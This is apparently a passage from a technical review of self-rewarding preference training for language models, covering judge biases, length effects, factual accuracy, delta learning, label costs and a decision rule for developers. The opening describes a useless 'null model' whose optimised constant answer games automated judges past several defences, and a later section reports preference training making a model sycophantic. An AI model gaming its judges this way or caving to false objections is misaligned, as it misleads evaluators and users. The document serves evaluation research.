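Length control raised the null model's score because its constant answer was short. Two simple defences also failed. The null model still won when the researchers optimised its answer on reworded judging instructions and tested it on the originals, and a filter for improbable text did not detect the answer.

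A self-rewarding model is unlikely to produce such text by accident, so the study doesn't show that published gains are false, but it does show that a useless model can get a very high score. Using a different judge would have exposed the simplest version of the trick. Before the automated search, the text had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but only 2.9% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. After a separate search against each Llama judge, its win rate was about 95% with both, so changing the judge protects better against accidental exploitation than against deliberate cheating.

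According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, the later Arena-Hard 2.0 has 500 new difficult prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, and can adjust for style. These changes broaden the benchmark and reduce the influence of formatting, but none is specifically a defence against a null model.

### When the judge prefers short answers

Judges usually favour long answers, but a bias towards short ones can be just as harmful. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) used DPO to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model's Chinese essays less formulaic. The prompts asked for about 300 characters. An outside model, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared each pair of essays in both orders, and only consistent verdicts became training labels.

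In 68% of the labelled pairs, the chosen essay was the shorter one. After training on 240 pairs, the model's median essay was 75 characters long, down from 237. Qian had set an acceptable range of lengths in advance, so the drop was apparent before the model reached a blind comparison.

Choosing pairs of similar length did not solve the problem. After training on pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters, the median essay length was still only 121. Qian suggests that the judge preferred a colloquial style, which tends to be brief, so training on that style also shortened the essays.

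The repair was to add a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen essay:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{w}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $w$ is the strength of the new term and $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen essay. DPO alone can reduce its loss while the chosen essay becomes less likely, and the new term discourages this. With $w = 0.3$, the essays grew longer but lost most of the improvement in style, whereas with $w = 0.1$ they kept it.

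| Model | Median characters | Blind win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 237 | – |
| DPO, 89 pairs | 151 | 83.3% |
| DPO, 240 pairs | 75 | Not tested |
| DPO with $w = 0.3$, 240 pairs | 173 | Not tested |
| DPO with $w = 0.1$, 240 pairs | 156 | 77.1% |

The repair was only partial, as the final median length was still about half of what was requested, although Qian also reports 213 characters for the same model. The model's win rate fell to 68.8% on pairs of essays whose lengths were within 100 characters of each other. It did no better than the model trained on 89 pairs, winning 47.9% of direct comparisons.

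The blind win rates are also weak evidence of quality. GLM-5.3-Flash both labelled the training data and judged the final essays, so training on its preferences could account for much of the result. Each win rate comes from 24 comparisons on only eight prompts. The length check was more informative than the judge here and required almost no resources.

### Human ratings and factual accuracy

Human evaluations of self-rewarded models appear to be rare outside the original paper. The closest is probably the dialogue experiment by Lee and colleagues, which used reinforcement learning rather than DPO. People preferred the trained model to its SFT baseline. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, they found that neither AI nor human feedback meaningfully improved on the baseline after correcting for length.

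Studies of related training methods compare model judges with people more directly, and their results are mixed. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), four of the researchers rated 150 examples without knowing which model had written each answer. The trained model that model judges scored highest ranked low with these raters, who found its answers too wordy.

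*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports better agreement between model judges and human raters. The trained model won 63.3% of blind comparisons by majority vote of four model judges, and 50.7% by majority vote of human raters. The gap comes mostly from ties. Excluding ties, the trained model won about 83% of comparisons according to the model judges and 85% according to the human raters.

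Factual accuracy can decline while win rates rise. AlpacaEval's documentation, as reproduced on ecosyste.ms, warns that automatic judges may favour style over factuality. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran one round of a version of the self-rewarding procedure on Llama 2 70B, with 20,000 new prompts. The trained model won 72.9% of comparisons with its SFT baseline on AlpacaEval. The researchers then split its answers into individual claims and checked each against outside text.

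| Prompts | Share of claims correct | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44.7% → 42.3% | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
| Factual prompts from AlpacaEval | 38.6% → 41.6% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 |
| FAVA, a set of knowledge questions | 54.4% → 52.9% | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 |

The share of correct claims fell slightly on two sets of prompts and rose on the third, but the number of false claims per answer rose on all three. Longer answers explain much of this increase, as the average AlpacaEval answer grew from 897 characters to 1,470. The trained model's answers also contain more correct information.

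Lin and colleagues reduced the errors by adding preference pairs in which the chosen response had a larger share of correct claims than the rejected one, according to a checker that looked up evidence. False claims in biographies fell from 35.0 to 30.3 per answer, and the model still won 51.7% of comparisons with the ordinary self-rewarded version. The labels for these pairs depended on retrieved text, so this version was no longer purely self-rewarding.

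There seems to be even less evidence about long conversations and real user tasks. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use single prompts, and MT-Bench has only two turns. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a better setting for such a test, where people compare two models' responses during their own conversations and the ranking adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

### How many human comparisons to collect

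A developer who wants to know whether self-rewarding has helped should start with human comparisons. The prompts should resemble the tasks the model is for, include some long conversations, and not be used for training or choosing a checkpoint. Raters should see the two models' answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which.

Let $p$ be the true share of decided comparisons that the trained model would win. To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

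$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

comparisons. For $p = 0.6$, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194.

| True preference for the trained model | Decided comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

Qian gives more cautious figures of 60, 100 and 300 for the first three rows. By either set, a human comparison of about 50 prompts, like Yuan and colleagues', can reliably detect only a large preference.

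Ties increase the number of prompts needed. If a quarter of comparisons are ties, a developer needs about 259 prompts to get 194 comparisons with a winner. If the trained model then wins 116 of those and loses 78, its win rate is 59.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. This would be good evidence of an improvement, but not of a large one.

Each comparison should use a different prompt, because several answers to one prompt tend to share the same strengths and weaknesses. Having three raters per pair makes the verdicts more reliable but doesn't count as three comparisons. In *BLEUBERI* (2025), two people compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and one favoured a particular model in 67.5% of them and the other in 52.5%. With only one rater, the conclusion could have depended on who that was.

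### Judges, style controls and objective tasks

Model judges can cover far more prompts than people can. An evaluation should ideally use at least three judges from different model families, none of which helped produce the seed data or labels. The judges should also be unrelated to the model under test, because *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model.

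Agreement between several judges can still be misleading. In *EvoRS* (2026), three judges from different developers agreed on 84% of pairs, but their combined ranking agreed with a human one on only 71%. The 71% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 20 groups of answers. A developer can test each judge against the human comparisons, especially on pairs where people preferred the shorter or plainer answer.

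The developer should report plain and length-controlled win rates together, since the difference can be large, as it was for SAO. Before training, the developer should also set upper and lower limits on the median answer length. It is also useful to compare only answers of similar length, and to compare answers after another model has rewritten both in the same style. People should check a sample of the rewrites, because rewriting can introduce or remove mistakes.

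Objective tasks can show losses that neither people nor model judges notice. The tasks should include mathematics with known answers, code with tests and factual questions. For long factual answers, the number of false claims matters as well as the share of claims that are correct. If win rates rise while these results get worse, the model has probably become more pleasing but less reliable.

### A baseline with the same inference budget

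The trained model should also compete with the starting model when both can use the same amount of computation per prompt. Suppose the trained model's answers average 500 tokens and the starting model's average 250. The extra length alone might explain a higher win rate, so the developer should try two versions of the starting model:

- one with an instruction to answer in more detail, adjusted until its answers also average 500 tokens
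- one that writes two ordinary answers and picks the better one itself

The second version also generates about 500 tokens if it gives its choice as a single letter. But it must read both answers, so a strict comparison would measure total computation rather than tokens generated.

If the detailed version does as well as the trained model, a change of prompt could have replaced the training. The second version tests whether training achieved more than filtering would have. If that comparison is a draw, training can still be worthwhile if the trained model can give shorter answers without losing quality, because it would then need less computation per prompt. The developer can test this by asking the trained model for answers of about 250 tokens and repeating the human comparison.

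## Choosing between self-labelled data and other preference data

Self-labelling is one of several ways to get preference pairs, and most developers can use more than one. The main sources of labels compare as follows.

| Source of labels | What the developer needs | Licensing | Label quality | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | A model that can judge its own responses | The model's own licence | Varies widely by model and task | Its biases can grow each round |
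| People | Money, time and clear instructions | Agreements with the labellers | Closest to what users want, but noisy | Labellers miss errors in difficult work |
| Stronger model | Permission to show it the data | Its provider may restrict training on its outputs | Usually good | The trained model picks up its tastes |
| Separate reward model | A suitable model, or labels to train one | The licences of the model and its data | Good on familiar kinds of response | Training exploits its mistakes |
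| Program | Answer keys, tests or formal statements | The licence of the problem set | Best, where it applies | Wrong responses that pass |

Self-labelling avoids the terms that come with an outside labeller, but the prompts and the starting model still have licences. A developer who plans to release a model should check those licences before generating any data.

### What 10,000 pairs might cost

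There are few published prices for labels. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put the cost of GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3, an open family of models, at about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts. That is 3.7 cents per prompt. The other figures in this example are assumptions:

- An 8-billion-parameter model costs 20 cents per million tokens, whether it reads or writes them.
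- It writes four responses of 500 tokens to each prompt, except that people and the size rule compare only two.
- For written self-scores, it judges each response three times, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 150 each time. Half the prompts produce a pair, so it needs 20,000 prompts.
- To read the probability of "Yes", it reads 1,000 tokens per response. A reward model of the same size reads 600.
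- Half the problems with an answer key produce both a right and a wrong response.
- A person earns $30 an hour and takes five minutes per pair.

| Method | Responses | Labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefer the larger of two models | $2 | $0 | $2 |
| Existing answer key | $8 | Almost nothing | $8 |
| Existing reward model | $4 | $5 | $9 |
| Self-labels from the probability of "Yes" | $4 | $8 | $12 |
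| Self-labels from written scores | $8 | $55 | $63 |
| GPT-4o at the Tülu 3 price | $4 | $369 | $373 |
| One person per pair | $2 | $25,000 | About $25,000 |

Human labels are far more expensive than automatic ones, and would still cost $5,000 if each pair took one minute. The cost differences among the automatic methods are too small to determine the choice in most projects, and their order can reverse. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about nine times as much computation per token, so its written self-scores would cost about $500, more than GPT-4o's labels.

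The table leaves out the costs that probably matter more, such as writing the answer keys, training the reward model or preparing the seed data. At the same hourly rate, a human comparison on 259 prompts to check whether training helped would cost about $650, ten times as much as the written self-scores.

The number of responses per prompt also affects the budget. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, recommend sampling more responses when labels are scarce and fewer when generation is the bottleneck. They studied reward models rather than DPO, and a person picking the best of many responses has more to read.

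### Imitating a stronger model

A developer with access to a stronger model can ask it for answers instead of labels. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. For labels, they followed the usual procedure at the time, fine-tuning a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of their prompts and then running DPO on the rest with labels from GPT-4. For answers, they used ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

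GPT-4 also judged the final models, using the same instructions as for the training labels, which should have favoured DPO. The AI feedback raised win rates, by more than 10 percentage points for some models, but fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the full procedure for every base model. When GPT-4 wrote the initial answers as well as the labels, DPO added little or nothing, which suggests that much of its apparent benefit had come from compensating for the weak teacher that wrote the initial answers.

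Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference training on the student's own answers improves the student, but imitating the teacher works better because the student's samples contain almost no answers as good as the teacher's.

Self-rewarding is for cases where there is no such teacher, so the result is not direct evidence against it. A developer also cannot simply train the model to imitate its own best answers instead, since Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on responses the model had given perfect scores did not help. The result does help in interpreting reported gains, because a model that starts from weak seed data might have improved just as much with better seed data. In the SynPO experiments, for example,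 fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's answers accounted for more than half of Llama 3's total gain.

Newer starting models have given the opposite result. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained on about 2.3 million examples, many with answers from strong models. Further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B lowered its benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, although Qwen3 32B scored 83.2. DPO with those same answers as the preferred ones and answers from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones raised the average to 72.9. The developers suggest that the Qwen3 32B answers were no longer better than what the model had already learnt to imitate. Sharma and colleagues started from base models, which had much more to gain from imitation.

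### Learning from two weak answers

The DPO data for Olmo 3 relies on what Geng and colleagues call delta learning. They propose that a preference pair can improve a model even if both responses are worse than the model's own, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one. The difference between the two gives the direction in which to train the model.

A simple test used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and reversing the pairs reduced it to 1.1. DPO had taught the model to write more headings rather than exactly three. The same effect can let a strong model improve from pairs of weaker responses, but it can also turn a small difference in style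 into a very large one.

The main experiment trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training. A small model wrote every chosen response and a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response, and no judge compared the two. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| DPO data | Chosen model's own score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
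| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, labelled by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The best pairs from weak models did as well as data from much stronger models. However, Qwen 2.5 3B was stronger than the starting model on MATH, scoring 63.1 against 31.2. The GSM8K result with Llama 3.2 3B is clearer evidence that a weaker model's pairs can help, because Llama scored 75.7 and the starting model 76.0, yet training on Llama's pairs raised the starting model's score to 81.5.

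The preferred response has to be better on average, but not in every pair. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B pairs, and relabelling them with GPT-4o's choices gave a similar score of 62.9. Larger quality gaps helped up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. Training on pairs that preferred Qwen 72B's responses to those of the 32B or 14B version made the model worse, perhaps because both responses were much better than its own and DPO lowered the probability of both.

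Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Each input $x$ is a vector drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a model with parameters $\theta$ answers 1 if $\theta \cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The correct answers follow the same rule with a unit vector $\theta^*$ in place of $\theta$. A model's accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

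The student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's answer $y_c$ to the weaker teacher's answer $y_r$. The gradient of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is $(y - \sigma(\theta \cdot x))\,x$, so the student's own prediction cancels when we subtract one gradient from the other. The average update is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_c - y_r)\,x\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}\right)$$

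where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the teachers' parameters. Its component along $\theta^*$ is $(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, however weak both are.

The update also contains the teachers' errors. The student improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine and $s$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors matches the student's own error. Suppose the teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3, or accuracies of about 67% and 60%, and the student has a cosine of 0.8, or about 80%. The left side is 0.072, so training helps if $s$ is below 0.09. With many dimensions and unrelated errors, $s$ is close to zero. Real language models learn from similar text and may share errors, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a given pair of models will work.

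In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments to reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B to prefer solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model to those from a 3-billion-parameter one, without checking any answers. This worked about as well as using solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, with an answer checker to separate right from wrong.

They also tested whether correct labels mattered by pairing solutions from a single model. Preferring right answers to wrong ones raised the average mathematics score from about 71.1% to 73.0%. The other combinations, including preferring wrong answers to right ones, reached at least 71.9%, so correct labels accounted for only part of a small gain. A developer who sees a similar improvement from self-labels should repeat the run with the labels reversed before attributing it to the model's judgement.

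### When two models write the responses

If one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one, every habit that differs between them becomes part of the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure how well a single feature predicts which response is the chosen one:

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|p_f(\theta_c) - p_f(\theta_r)\big|$$

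Here $p_f(\theta_c)$ and $p_f(\theta_r)$ are the shares of each model's responses that have feature $f$. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, a rule based only on bullet points correctly identifies the larger model's response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce that accuracy.

Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on responses that came from many models and were labelled by a judge, and its average on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. When only two models wrote responses to the same prompts, the average change across several such pairs was −0.14 points. In one dataset, a classifier that saw only formatting could separate chosen from rejected responses perfectly. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge improved the average for three of four other student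 models, but the gains were well below those from judged data.

This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results, and the reason isn't clear. The two teams trained different models and mostly used different generators. In some of Curci and colleagues' pairs, both generators were much stronger than the student. Geng and colleagues also found that such pairs could do harm, but that probably doesn't explain the poor results when Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected responses.

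Benchmarks may also fail to detect damage from preference training. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked Olmo 3 7B factual questions, then objected to its correct answers. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Training only on the pairs of Qwen3 32B and 0.6B responses raised the rate to 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs lowered it to 0.6%. The data contained no conversations in which the model gave in to a false objection.

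Across 15 pairs of teacher models, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ explained 76% of the variation in the student's sycophancy, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are how often the writers of the chosen and rejected responses, respectively, give in to a false objection. If one model writes both responses under the same instructions, the two rates are equal and the logarithm is zero. For the same reason, Curci and colleagues' formula gives 50% for every feature. Only the judge can then introduce a systematic difference between the chosen and rejected responses. This is an advantage of self-generated responses, whoever labels them.

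### Self-generated responses without self-assigned labels

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, found that a model's own refusals worked better than human-written ones for DPO. To train Bilibili's 1.9-billion-parameter chat model to refuse unsafe requests, they first used human-written refusals as the chosen responses and the model's ordinary answers as the rejected ones. The human refusals were improbable under the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. Instructing the model to refuse and using those refusals as the chosen responses avoided both problems.

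A fixed rule, not the model's judgement, marked the refusal as the preferred response, and the team decided which requests were unsafe. For writing tasks, the team labelled sampled responses with a reward model. For instruction following, people built and labelled the pairs. The report compares the model mainly with others from 2023 and 2024, so it may not reflect the newest practice.

Pairing an outside answer with the model's own can also produce bad labels. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) taught a model new facts, then used reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. About two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually right and differed only in style. Ordinary DPO did not improve accuracy. Accuracy improved when they had a judge find the pairs with a correct rejected answer, reversed those pairs, and gave them a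 weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of rejected answers that were wrong. If $p$ is a third, the weight is a half, and the effects of style cancel at the start of training.

Olmo 3 also gets its labels from outside the model. Blank and colleagues report that the version without extended reasoning uses 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen3 models, 125,000 GPT-4.1-judged pairs from 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs.

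| Model and stage | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, DPO | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | Size rule |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO | The same two models and a pool of 23 | Size rule and GPT-4.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think, reinforcement learning | The model under training | Programs, and Qwen3 32B for general chat |
| Index, DPO for writing | Sampled model responses | Reward model |
| Index, DPO for safety | The model under training | Fixed rule |

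Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses programs to check mathematics, code and whether a response follows precise instructions, and uses Qwen3 32B to score general chat, with or without a reference answer. On a development version of the 7B model, reinforcement learning alone raised the benchmark average from 70.1 to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1, though each figure comes from one run. DPO and reinforcement learning can therefore complement each other, and a developer can use different labels for each.

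Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses its own critiques as a reward, but in reinforcement learning rather than DPO. Two detailed reports show that developers who use a model's own responses don't necessarily trust it to label them. The reports can't show what the whole industry does, particularly as many companies publish little about their preference data.

### The case for and against self-labelling

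The case for self-labelling is strongest when no better judge exists. A developer whose model is already the best at a task has no stronger model to use as a judge, and people may be too slow or unable to assess the work. Self-labels can also compete with outside ones, as in SAO, where Gemma's own labels led to higher win rates than GPT-4o's labels did.

Privacy is another reason to use self-labelled data, but privacy alone does not require the model to judge itself. A hospital may be unable to send patients' questions to a commercial provider, but it could run an open-weight judge or reward model on its own computers.

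Supporters can also argue that self-labelled data matches the model being trained. The Index refusals are an example, but the advantage is not always large. Mistral 7B's win rate was 71.1% when Sharma and colleagues trained it on its own responses and 68.5% when they trained it on Llama 7B's. Llama 7B did slightly better with Mistral's responses than with its own. A developer can also keep this advantage while using an outside judge to label the model's own responses.

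The case against self-labelling is that it saves little money where a good outside judge is available, and adds a risk that is hard to detect. An outside judge has biases too, but they are less likely to match the model's mistakes, and they don't change as the model trains. A developer who self-labels responsibly also needs people to check the labels and the final model, which uses up much of the saving. Meta-Rewarding and similar methods improve on the basic procedure, but add settings to tune and ways for a run to fail.

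### A decision rule

A developer can work through the options in this order, separately for each type of task:

1. If a program can check the answers, use it to label the model's own responses. If only some problems have answers, use those first.
2. If a stronger model is available and its terms and the data's privacy allow it, fine-tune on its answers until this stops helping. Then have it judge pairs of the model's own responses.
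3. If there is no stronger model, test existing reward models and the model itself on the same 200 pairs of its responses, with human labels for comparison. A judge that guesses will usually agree with people on 43% to 57% of them. Use the more accurate judge, and if the two are close, prefer the separate one because its errors are less likely to match the model's.
4. If neither judge is clearly better than guessing, try another judging method, then pay for human labels on the most important prompts. If people can't agree on the labels either, don't run DPO on that task.
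5. If self-labelling is the best option left, run one round. Compare the result with the starting model and with a run on pairs from a larger and a smaller model, which costs almost nothing to produce. Continue only if the self-labelled model wins a human comparison and does no worse on factual accuracy, safety and sycophancy.
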